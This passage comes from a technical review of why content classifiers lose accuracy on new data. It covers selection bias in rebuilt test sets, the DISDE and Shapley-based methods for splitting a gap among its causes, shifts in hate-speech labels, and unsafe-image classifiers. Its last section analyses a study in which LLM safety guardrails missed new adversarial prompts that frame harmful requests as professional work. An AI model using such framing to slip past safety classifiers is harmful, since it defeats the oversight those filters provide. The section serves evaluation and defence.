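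Hardness also depends on the model. In the speech experiments, the hardness gap on the same shortened clips was 30.4 points for RawNet2 and 8.4 for WhisperDF. Much of what RawNet2 could not detect was therefore still detectable.

Training can also fail. Giboulot and colleagues found that their network usually learned nothing useful from images with very strong sharpening. They had tried to make the task easier by starting with longer hidden messages, which leave more evidence, and shortening them in stages. A better training procedure might have succeeded, so the failure does not prove that the evidence was missing.

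Even a successfully trained reference model may not be the best model available. In another of their experiments, a detector trained on photographs taken at a light sensitivity of ISO 1250 had an error of 16.2% on photographs taken at ISO 1000, compared with 18.0% for the reference model trained on ISO 1000 photographs. The difference gap was −1.8 points. This may be chance, or the noisier photographs may have been better training material.

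If testers have ruled out shortcuts, a low reference error shows that the new data contain enough evidence for detection. A high reference error may be due to the particular model or its training, so testers would need to see several strong models fail, even with plenty of training data, before claiming that a tool's fakes are inherently hard to detect.

Difficulty can also be measured without training a model. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and Lin (2022) measure how hard an image is to recognise by how long people need to view it. They found that models had lower accuracy and a larger generalisation gap on harder images, which suggests that hardness and difference can reinforce each other. Viewing time is less suitable for detectors of generated images, because people cannot see much of the evidence these detectors use.

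### Hardness created by selection

New test items can be harder because of how researchers selected them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that selection explained most of the drop in accuracy on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set.

Recht and colleagues showed each candidate image to about ten paid annotators, along with a label such as "goldfish". An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who accepted the label. Images with a high selection frequency are usually easier for classifiers, so the team chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

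With only ten annotators, the measured frequency depends partly on chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. If each fair coin is flipped ten times, about one in 1,024 will land heads every time and seem to match the rigged coins. In another ten flips, each of these fair coins will land heads five times on average.

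The original ImageNet images had already passed a strict selection, while the new candidates came from a broad pool with many poor matches to their labels. When a new image and an original image had the same high measured frequency, the new image's measurement was therefore more likely to be too high by chance. Engstrom and colleagues show in a simplified model that the new test set is a mixture of the intended images and the unselected pool. The intended images have a weight of n/(n + 4) for n annotators under the distributions in their illustration, which is 71% for ten annotators and 91% for 40.

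Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again with 40 annotators per image. Recht and colleagues had reported averages of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. The new measurements were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new images, which had seemed slightly easier, were harder. Changes in how Engstrom's team recruited annotators probably raised both figures, but the same bias appeared in the original annotations. When the team repeated the selection using five of the original annotators instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

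Reweighting the new images to match the original selection frequencies gives an estimate of how much of the gap came from selection. Before reweighting, the average gap across the tested classifiers was 11.7 points. Reweighting directly with the 40-annotator measurements reduced it to 5.7 points. A statistical model that allowed for random error in those measurements reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Selection therefore accounted for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

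Both teams agree that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues showed that using only the easiest candidate images restored the original accuracies almost exactly, and they took the drop to mean that classifiers perform badly on slightly harder images. Engstrom and colleagues later showed that the extra difficulty came largely from a flaw in the matching.

The correction also weakens an argument against overfitting. Researchers had tuned their classifiers on the original test images for years, which could have inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues thought this unlikely, because each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and overfitting should have produced less than one. The corrected figure was 1.01 ± 0.09, so newer classifiers no longer clearly gained more on the new test than on the old one. The remaining 3.6-point gap could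 come from overfitting, a real shift in the images, or differences between annotators that the statistical model did not include.

The same bias can affect tests of content classifiers. Suppose the company wants to compare old and new fakes that look equally realistic, and asks three people to rate each image. If the new tool's output is generally more realistic than the old tool's, new fakes with middling ratings will often have been rated too low. The new fakes in the matched sample will then be more realistic than the old ones, and the company may wrongly attribute any extra misses to some other property of the tool. The company can check the matching by asking new people to rate the selected images. If they rate the new fakes higher than the old ones, the matching has failed.

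## Can a gap be divided among its causes?

A reference model can show how much of a gap comes from harder inputs, but not which inputs are responsible. The new data may contain unfamiliar kinds of input, or more of the familiar kinds on which the classifier already did badly. The classifier may also make more errors on inputs that look the same as before. Cai and colleagues developed DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition") to estimate how much each of these three causes contributes. It needs labelled samples of the old and new data but does not require retraining the classifier.

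### A worked example

Suppose a platform trained a content classifier when all its uploads were photographs or screenshots. The platform has since introduced stickers (small illustrations that users add to messages), and people now post more screenshots.

| Kind of upload | Share of old data | Error rate on old data | Share of new data | Error rate on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80% | 4% | 30% | 4% |
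| Screenshots | 20% | 14% | 50% | 18% |
| Stickers | 0% | none to measure | 20% | 45% |
| All uploads | 100% | 6% | 100% | 19.2% |

The gap is 13.2 percentage points. To divide it, the platform could change one thing at a time, but it has no old error rate for stickers. DISDE therefore compares old and new error rates only on a shared distribution, S, made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both data sets. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of inputs of kind x in the old and new data, the share of that kind in S is proportional to

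p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The result is 0.218 for photographs, 0.143 for screenshots and zero for stickers. Scaling these values to add up to 100% makes S 60.4% photographs and 39.6% screenshots.

Let e_old(x) and e_new(x) be the error rates on inputs of kind x in the old and new data, and let avg_S, avg_old and avg_new be averages over the three distributions. Then

gap = [avg_S(e_old) − avg_old(e_old)] + [avg_S(e_new) − avg_S(e_old)] + [avg_new(e_new) − avg_S(e_new)]

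The table gives each bracket a short name.

| Term | What changes | Error rate before → after | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar-input term | Difficult inputs that were already in the old data become more common | 6.0% → 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Relation term | The same kinds of input have a different error rate | 8.0% → 9.5% | 1.6 |
| New-input term | Inputs that were rare or absent in the old data appear | 9.5% → 19.2% | 9.7 |

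(The points add up to 13.3 because of rounding.)

Stickers account for about 6.5 points of the new-input term; without them, the error rate on the new data would be 12.75%. The other 3.2 points arise because S has a smaller share of screenshots than the new data. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the familiar-input and new-input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest treating the two as similar in practice. Here the two terms total 11.6 points.

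S can also be defined by other formulas, and Cai and colleagues mention two. One makes each input's share in S proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which in this example gives 2.0, 1.6 and 9.6 points. The other includes an input only if its shares in the two data sets differ by less than some factor, and then weights it by p(x) + q(x). With a factor of 3, the split is 1.9, 1.6 and 9.8 points. With a factor of 2.6, photographs no longer count as shared, and the split becomes 8.0, 4.0 and 1.2. Cai and colleagues prefer their main formula partly because it needs no such cut-off. Their own experiments gave broadly similar results with the alternatives.

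### Where the weights come from

Because real images don't fall into three distinct kinds whose shares can be counted, DISDE trains a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell whether an item came from the old data or the new. If the two samples are equally large, the correct probability that an item is new, π(x), equals q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Weighting each old item by π(x) and each new item by 1 − π(x) makes both samples resemble S.

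In the example, an old photograph gets a weight of 0.27 and an old screenshot 0.71. A new photograph gets 0.73, a new screenshot 0.29 and a sticker zero. The weighted error rates are then 8.0% for the old sample and 9.5% for the new one, as in the table. If new items make up a share α of the pooled samples, the weights become

old item: π / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π))

new item: (1 − π) / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π))

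The domain classifier has to estimate probabilities well, so it should score only items it did not train on. A simple check is whether its average probability matches α. The old error rate should also come from items the content classifier did not train on, or overfitting will add to the gap.

DISDE works for measures that average a score over individual items, such as the error rate. It does not work directly for F1, or for AUC, which compares pairs of items. A company interested in recall can apply DISDE to the fakes alone and count each miss as an error.

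### Tests with a known cause

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They chose this task because they could create the cause of the gap. They trained one model on data from West Virginia, leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. They trained two other models on data with too many people aged 25 or under and tested them on the general population.

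| What was wrong with the training data | Familiar-input term | Relation term | New-input term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information on education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The standard errors were about one point or less. In each case, the largest term matches the problem the researchers had created. Adding education to the first model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

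The terms are a less reliable guide to the remedy. In the last row, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the new-input term is more than twice the familiar-input term, which might suggest collecting more data. Reweighting worked because the training data already included a few older people.

### Averaging over the order of changes

DISDE changes the error rates at one fixed point, halfway between the old mix of inputs and the new. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) instead averages each change's effect over every possible order of changes. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from a method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

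Without the stickers, the new data in the example are 37.5% photographs and 62.5% screenshots, and the gap is 6.75 points. If the mix changes first, it adds 4.25 points, and the higher error rate on screenshots then adds 2.5. In the opposite order, the error rate adds 0.8 points and the mix adds 5.95. Each cause's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, which is 5.1 points for the mix and 1.65 for the error rate. DISDE gives a similar split, with 5.3 points for its two input terms together and 1.5 for the relation term.

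The method can also divide a gap among more than two causes. Researchers first draw a causal graph of which variables influence which others. Each variable's distribution given its direct causes is a mechanism that may have changed. The method reweights the old data to estimate performance under every combination of old and new mechanisms, then calculates each mechanism's share of the gap as a Shapley value.

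Zhang and colleagues tested a method of dividing a gap among its causes on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the Midwestern United States, removing some of the older patients to create a known shift, and tested it on 250 patients from the South. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding data on older Midwestern patients to the training set reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%, and worked better than adding the 250 Southern patients or training only on them.

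These results depend on the causal graph, and data alone usually cannot show whether the graph is right. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same gap could arise because a change in the inputs changed the labels, or the reverse. The correct division is different in each case.

Content classification tasks differ in whether the label depends on the input. Annotators read a post before they label it hateful, so the label depends on the post. With generated images, someone first chooses a camera or a generator, and the image depends on that choice. Dividing a gap into "inputs" and "labels given inputs" suits the image case less well, because a new generator changes both.

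### Single variables and affected subgroups

In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) attribute a gap to individual variables without a full causal graph. They suppose that only one variable or set of variables has shifted, and measure how well this explains the changes in performance across groups of people. A variable's importance is how much it adds to that explanation, averaged over all sets of the other variables.

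They applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on general patients and 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because the two groups had different characteristics. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages was little help. The new method gave high importance to only two diagnoses, both related to drug use or mental health. Doctors at the hospital found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

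Averages can also hide a large drop in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for such groups. The user sets the minimum group size and the minimum drop in performance that matter. SHIFT looks for an affected group in one part of the data and tests it on the rest. It does this separately for changes in the inputs and for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If it finds a group, it tests which variables could explain the drop.

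Singh and colleagues used SHIFT on another model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital, trained at an academic hospital and applied at one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The leading explanation for both kinds of change was the number of emergency visits, but the researchers then found that this number was recorded differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the discrepancy, SHIFT no longer detected a significant drop from changed inputs.

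The apparent difference in population was therefore partly a difference in data processing. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that methods should separate these two causes and measure their joint effect. The equivalent on a platform would be to distinguish a change in what people upload from a change in how the platform compresses it.

Different methods can also point to different variables. Both teams, which share several members, studied models trained in Nebraska to predict whether people have public health insurance, then applied in Louisiana. Feng and colleagues found that income was the most important variable behind the changed relation, whereas SHIFT, which placed income in its employment group, pointed to demographic variables. This may be partly because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as background variables, which their method does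 not score for importance.

### Use on content classifiers

No published study appears to have applied DISDE to a content classifier, but researchers use it elsewhere. For example, *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) adapts it to consumer panels simulated by language models.

The closest application is a small experiment with SHIFT in the appendix to Singh and colleagues' paper. They took a language model fine-tuned to recognise toxic comments and compared its accuracy on comments that mention women with its accuracy on all others. The difference was only 1.3%, but SHIFT found a group of at least 5% of comments on which changed inputs lowered accuracy by more than 5%. It found no significant effect of a changed relation between comments and labels (p = 0.83).

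Singh and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare the comments and checked them by hand. The affected comments more often discussed politics, society, race and identity. The experiment suggests that SHIFT can work on text, but both sets of comments came from the same collection, so the experiment does not show how well the method would diagnose a failure on a new platform or a new tool. It also does not divide the 1.3% among causes.

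### When old and new inputs do not overlap

DISDE needs some inputs that could have come from either data set. Without them, S does not exist, and Cai and colleagues state that the division is then invalid. Zhang and colleagues' method has a stricter requirement. Everything in the new data must have a counterpart in the old, so the method could not be used if stickers appeared only in the new data.

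Fakes from a new tool may overlap very little with old ones. *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?* (2023) plotted several collections of fake faces using a pretrained detector's internal features, and each collection had its own distribution. A detector trained on one well-known collection, FaceForensics++, did little better than guessing on another, CelebDF-v2. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, so it is only rough evidence about overlap, but a domain classifier might well separate such collections almost perfectly.

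The software would still produce numbers if the overlap were tiny. Suppose the company in the running example pools 1,000 old and 1,000 new fakes. The domain classifier gives 990 of the new fakes a 99.9% probability of being new, and the other ten a probability of 50%. Those ten fakes receive 83% of the weight. The weighted miss rate is therefore about as precise as one based on 14 ordinary fakes, and if that rate is 40%, its standard error is about 13 points. The ten fakes may also be unusual, such as nearly blank images that contain little trace of any tool.

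A difference in file format can also remove the overlap. If the old fakes are all JPEGs and the new ones are all WebPs, a domain classifier given the pixels may separate them by compression alone, even when the pictures are otherwise alike. The company could describe the images by features that don't depend on format, such as subject and size. The old and new fakes would then overlap, but any effect of the format would be counted in the relation term.

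### What the description leaves out

If x is the exact file, the classifier gives it the same score in both data sets, so the error rate for that file can change only if its label does. If x is a broader description, such as "screenshot", the error rate can also change because the new screenshots differ from the old ones. The relation term includes both effects.

In the worked example, the error rate on screenshots rose from 14% to 18%. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of screenshots with a light background and 30% of those with a dark one, in both the old and new data. If dark screenshots rose from 20% to 40% of all screenshots, that change explains the whole increase. The table shows how the split of the same 13.2 points depends on what the platform records.

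| Description of each upload | Familiar-input term | Relation term | New-input term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.2 | 0 |
| Sticker or not | 0 | 6.75 | 6.45 |
| Photograph, screenshot or sticker | 2.0 | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| The same, with light and dark screenshots separate | 2.2 | 0 | 11.0 |

The platform's relation term could therefore be anywhere from zero to 13.2 points even if its labelling policy had not changed. A real change in how uploads are labelled, such as new annotators applying the policy more strictly, would contribute to the same term. To check for such a change, the platform would need the old and new annotators to label the same uploads.

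Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Shift Happens* why unrecorded properties have this effect. If a hidden property influences both the inputs and the labels, a change in how common it is can alter P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) all at once. The relation between inputs and labels may be stable among items that share the same value of the hidden property, but nobody can see this in data that do not record it. The source of a text can be such a property, and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) provides software for testing text classifiers whose results are confounded by it.

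A more detailed description reduces this problem, but it also makes old and new items easier to tell apart, which reduces the overlap. A common compromise is to describe each item by the internal features of a neural network, but the division then depends on what the network has learned. Cai and colleagues showed this with two classifiers of land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One had ordinary training, while the other, DANN, was trained to make the features of old and new images hard to tell apart.

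| Training method | Total gap | Familiar-input term | Relation term | New-input term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| DANN | 7.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

DANN made the features of the old and new images more alike, which reduced the two input terms. But images with similar features now had different error rates in the old and new data, so the total gap hardly changed. The data and labels were the same for both classifiers, so a large relation term for one of them came from its features and would have been a poor reason to suspect the labels.

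### Which term is generalisation failure?

The new-input term seems the closest match for generalisation failure, since it measures errors on inputs that training hardly covered. On that reading, generalisation failure would account for 9.7 of the 13.2 points in the worked example.

That reading assumes that the platform meant the classifier to cover stickers, and that stickers contain enough evidence for a better classifier to use. DISDE cannot show the second because it does not train a better classifier. Also, 3.2 of the 9.7 points came from screenshots, which were already in the training data.

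A generalisation failure can also appear in the other terms. Suppose the detector in the running example treats JPEG compression as a sign of a genuine photograph, so it misses 65% of JPEG fakes but only 5% of PNG fakes, whichever tool made them. If 5% of the old fakes and about 58% of the new ones are JPEGs, the miss rate rises from 8% to 40%, as in the original example.

If the company records the file format, DISDE assigns about 5 points to the familiar-input term and 27 to the new-input term. If it does not, DISDE assigns all 32 points to the relation term, even though the detector, its shortcut and its mistakes are the same.

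Zhang and colleagues' method can identify a failed shortcut more directly if someone has recorded the relevant property. In one experiment, they coloured images of handwritten digits so that the colour matched the label 85% of the time and the digit's shape matched it 75% of the time. A network trained in the ordinary way learned to rely on colour. When they changed the relation between colour and label, the method attributed the network's whole drop in accuracy to that change. For a second network, which had been trained not to depend on colour, the method attributed almost nothing to the same change.

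The researchers knew to include colour because they had added it themselves. A company that already suspects file format does not need to divide the gap, because it could check this directly with a crossed test of formats.

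## What does a gap mean for classifiers of harmful content?

Unlike a label for generated images, which records how the file was made, a label for hateful posts depends on what a policy forbids and on how annotators read both the policy and the post. Two careful teams can therefore label the same post differently, and a classifier that agrees with one team will be wrong by the other's standard.

### New labels for the same posts

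Suppose a platform tests a hate-speech classifier on 1,000 posts, 200 of which its annotators label as hateful. The classifier flags 180 of these and 40 of the other 800. The platform then extends its policy to cover hostile stereotypes, and the annotators relabel 100 posts from acceptable to hateful. The classifier had flagged 10 of those 100. It still flags the same 220 posts, because neither the posts nor the classifier has changed.

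| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 200 | 300 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 180 | 190 |
| Other posts flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Recall | 90% | 63% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 4.3% |
| Precision | 82% | 86% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 86% |

Changing 10% of the labels can't move accuracy by more than 10 points, but recall fell by 27 points because the relabelling added posts to a small class and the classifier had missed most of those posts. Someone who saw only the two recall figures might think unfamiliar posts had caused the drop.

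To check, the platform can have the new annotators label some of the old posts. If recall on those posts also falls to about 63%, the gap comes from the new annotators' labelling.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) points out that when training and test data give the same text contradictory labels, it is unclear which decision would count as good generalisation. A platform therefore has to say which policy the classifier should follow before calling a gap a generalisation failure.

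Annotators also disagree under a single policy. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Of all disagreement, 42.6% was over whether a post was hateful or offensive. Classifiers were 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones, and two alternative training methods did not close this gap. With a gap of that size, accuracy would fall by 6.6 points if 60% of the posts in a new test set were disputed instead of 30%. Better training might not recover the loss, since the annotators could not agree on the correct labels.

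### Moving a classifier between data sets

Hate-speech classifiers usually do worse on data sets other than the one they were trained on. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes this to differing definitions of hate speech and to shortcuts that work in only one data set. Some of the scores on the original data sets were also too high. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reports that in one widely used set of tweets, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech, and their tweets appear in both the training and the test data. A classifier could do well there by recognising what those two people write about. "Football" was among the words most strongly associated with hate speech in that data set.

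Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, tried to separate the effect of definitions from that of content. They trained a classifier on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Annotators had labelled a comment toxic if it was likely to make someone leave the conversation. They then tested the classifier on two collections of tweets labelled for abuse, hate, sexism and racism.

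To measure the effect of content, they used software to sort the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics. Eleven of these, such as editing and copyright, were specific to Wikipedia and covered 54% of the comments. They sorted the tweets into the same 20 topics and retrained the classifier without the harmless comments on the 11 Wikipedia-specific topics.

| Kind of tweet | Share flagged | Share flagged, general topics only | Share flagged after retraining |
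|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| Sexist | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| Racist | 35% | 37% | 40% |

Retraining added only 2–5 points, and the large differences between kinds of tweet remained even among tweets on general topics. The subject of a tweet therefore mattered much less than the kind of abuse. The definition of "abusive" is close to Wikipedia's definition of "toxic", but the definition of "sexist" also covers tweets that misrepresent women without rude language.

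The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the differing definitions, because the Wikipedia comments also contained few examples of sexism or racism. Some of the missed tweets may not be toxic by Wikipedia's definition, in which case the classifier was right to pass them. Others may be toxic by that definition but of a kind that was rare in the training data. Annotators could separate the two groups by labelling the missed tweets under Wikipedia's definition.

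A single recall figure for all the offensive tweets would hide most of this. The classifier's overall recall was about 80% because 72% of those tweets were abusive. It would have been 54% if each of the four kinds had made up a quarter.

A classifier's ranking can also stay largely intact when the definition of harmful content changes. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) applied a toxicity classifier to 7,599 comments from another platform, which were labelled for hate speech instead of toxicity. Its AUC was 0.81, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with a separate measure of each comment's severity. A platform that wants to remove only the more severe comments may be able to use such a classifier with a higher threshold. But the classifier's probabilities were badly overconfident, so the platform could not rely on them as probabilities.

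The causes of a gap are harder to separate in larger studies. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) compared transfer across 14 languages and found similar patterns with two families of language models. The data sets also differed in platform, topic and annotation rules, so the results do not show that language itself caused the patterns. Pooling data sets does not remove conflicts between their labels. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) dealt with label conflicts between exact duplicates when it merged several collections, but notes that similar sentences with different labels are harder to find.

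Classifiers of harmful content can also fail when everyone uses the same labelling rule. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ordinary classifiers on CivilComments, a collection of online comments grouped by whether they are toxic and which identities they mention. The classifiers were 90.6% accurate on average but only 53.3% accurate on the worst group, which suggests that they used mentions of certain identities as a shortcut for judging toxicity. A generative classifier, which models how toxic and harmless comments are written, was 61.4% accurate on the worst group but less accurate on average, at 79.8%.

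### Controlled test cases

Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021 to find out which kinds of language cause hate-speech classifiers to fail. Its short, artificial sentences are grouped by the ability they test. Some express hatred plainly, while others use similar words harmlessly, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. Because the cases are simple, annotators seldom disagree about them. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) recounts that HateCheck revealed problems with counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, and differences in how well classifiers protected different groups.

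HateCheck has its own definition of hate speech, so a classifier trained on another definition could fail a case and still be following its training. *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) removed this problem by relabelling the cases to match the definition used in each classifier's training data. It split the published definitions of six data sets into parts, such as which groups can be targets and whether stereotypes count. It then trained classifiers on each data set and tested them on the matching HateCheck cases.

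Khurana and colleagues expected accuracy of at least 80% on these simple test sentences, but most of the classifiers fell short, even on kinds of hatred that their data sets' definitions explicitly covered. The training data explain some of the failures. One data set was meant to cover racism, but only 64 of its training tweets contained the word "black", and annotators had labelled just 11 of those as racist. Classifiers also did not transfer better between data sets with similar definitions, so conflicting definitions cannot explain all of the poor transfer, although the short, artificial test sentences also differ from real tweets.

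Researchers have since extended the method to other languages and media. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adapts it to Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam with the help of local experts, and adds disguised spellings in Singlish and Mandarin. *FBHM* (2026) applies functional tests to models that detect hateful memes, whose meaning may depend on the picture and text together.

*SoftHateBench* (2026) tests moderation models on a kind of hostility that HateCheck's plainly worded cases leave out. Its hostile posts are written as reasoned arguments and comply with the policy's wording. Whether missing such a post is an error depends on whether the platform enforces that wording or the policy's purpose.

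### Rules that change at test time

An ordinary classifier learns one policy from its training labels, whereas a language model can be given the policy along with the post. The correct answer is then well defined even if two policies disagree, but the model's verdict can depend on how the policy is worded. Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 493 definitions of hate speech and found that the verdicts of three language models changed with the complexity of the definition in the prompt.

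*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, covering comments on a news livestream, chat during an esports event, shopping reviews and discussions on a coding platform. Anything the rules did not forbid was allowed. The shopping rules forbade all insults, while the esports rules forbade only insults about gender.

GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even where the rules permit them. This is plausible, but part of the drop could come from lower prevalence, because fewer texts are likely to break the more permissive esports rules. If violations fell from 45% of the texts to 25%, for instance, precision would fall from 0.72 to 0.51 with no change in recall or the false positive rate. A clearer test would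 use only texts that one set of rules permits and another forbids, and count how often the model correctly changes its verdict.

Adding two examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models by 0.03. Under the changing rules, letting models reason at length before answering raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 for DeepSeek-v3.1 but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.55 for GLM-4.5.

The labels add some uncertainty because a committee of three language models supplied most of them. People decided only the cases on which all three disagreed. DeepSeek-v3.1 was on the committee and was also tested, which may have helped its score. The leading models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so newer ones may follow changing rules better.

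### Photographs and AI-made images

Classifiers of unsafe images, like detectors of generated images, can fail on images from a new tool even if the policy stays the same. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with about 10,000 images, roughly half from the web and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-made pictures, mostly from Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled both halves as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. The table shows F1 for sexual images.

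| Classifier | Images used in training | F1 on web images | F1 on AI-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| SD_Filter | Unknown | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-made | 0.692 | 0.815 |

MultiHeaded did better on AI-made images, which suggests that the classifiers trained on real images failed mainly because the AI-made ones were different. If AI-made images were simply harder to judge, MultiHeaded should have done worse on them too.

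The training images do not explain every result. Q16, another classifier trained on real images, had a lower F1 on AI-made images than on web images for violence (0.612 against 0.693) but a higher one for shocking content (0.836 against 0.630). GPT-4V, a general-purpose model, had almost the same overall F1 on both, 0.712 on web images and 0.707 on AI-made ones, but fell from 0.556 to 0.254 on hateful images. Some of these differences may come from the share of unsafe images, which affects F1 and was 36% overall for web images and 44% for AI-made ones.

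Qu and colleagues noticed that classifiers often missed AI-made images that had an artistic style or were arranged in a grid. To test this, they took real images that three classifiers had judged correctly and made some versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings and others that were split into grids. They discarded versions whose content had changed, leaving 17 originals and 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grids larger. Some decline was inevitable because they started only with correctly classified images, but the steady fall with stronger changes supports their explanation that style and layout contributed to the misses.

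Labels for harmful content are less certain than those in tests of generated images. Agreement between the annotators was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Qu and colleagues also call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe when presented as art. A classifier that passes a painted nude may therefore reflect a different policy from the annotators'.

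They also trained new classifiers on most of their images. The one with the highest F1 on the remaining images scored 0.859 there but only 0.365 on SMID, an older collection of photographs. SMID's labels record whether a picture is morally good or bad, and even GPT-4V scored only 0.532 on it, so much of the drop may come from this difference in labelling.

Newer studies confirm that safety classifiers vary widely in how well they judge AI-made images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 such images. The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion agreed with people on 59.0%, a research classifier on 73.5% and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%. Without matching results on photographs, these figures do not show how much each classifier's agreement fell because the images were AI-made. In *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025), moderation classifiers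 were only 20.9% and 24.5% accurate on AI-made optical illusions that contained hateful messages or symbols.

### Public and new prompts

Companies often use a separate classifier to screen requests to a chatbot. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten such classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, and Young concludes that it generalised best.

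About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, and this difference affects accuracy. Young gives each classifier's recall only for all 1,445 prompts together, but its recall on each set can be estimated from the published totals. The estimates for the new prompts are ranges because it is unclear how many of the ten harmless ones each classifier judged correctly.

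| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy although its recall hardly changed, because it was good at passing harmless prompts and the new set contained almost none. The change in the mix of prompts may also account for all of Granite-Guardian's loss. Its recall was steady but low, since it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set.

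Qwen3Guard's recall fell by 54 to 62 points, which the mix cannot explain. Chance is also unlikely to explain the drop, since Young puts the margin of error on the new set at 8.2 points. The uncertainty about new prompts in general is larger, because just over half of the set's 145 prompts use one of two styles, and prompts in the same style tend to be caught or missed together.

The classifier may have trained on the public prompts. *From Specialization to Generalization* distinguishes between training on only the text of a test item and training on its label as well, which would inflate the score more directly. Young suspects such contamination but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it.

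The new prompts may also be harder to classify. Many present a harmful request as ordinary professional work and avoid openly harmful wording, so a classifier has to infer the purpose. Young wrote them to test styles that seemed likely to succeed, so they are more like a stress test than a sample of normal traffic.

Some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about labels. A question that sounds professional can have an innocent purpose, and a classifier's maker may have decided to allow it. Young's annotators agreed very closely (kappa = 0.89), but this shows only that they applied one rule consistently, and each classifier's maker may have used a different one.

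Different controls would separate these explanations:

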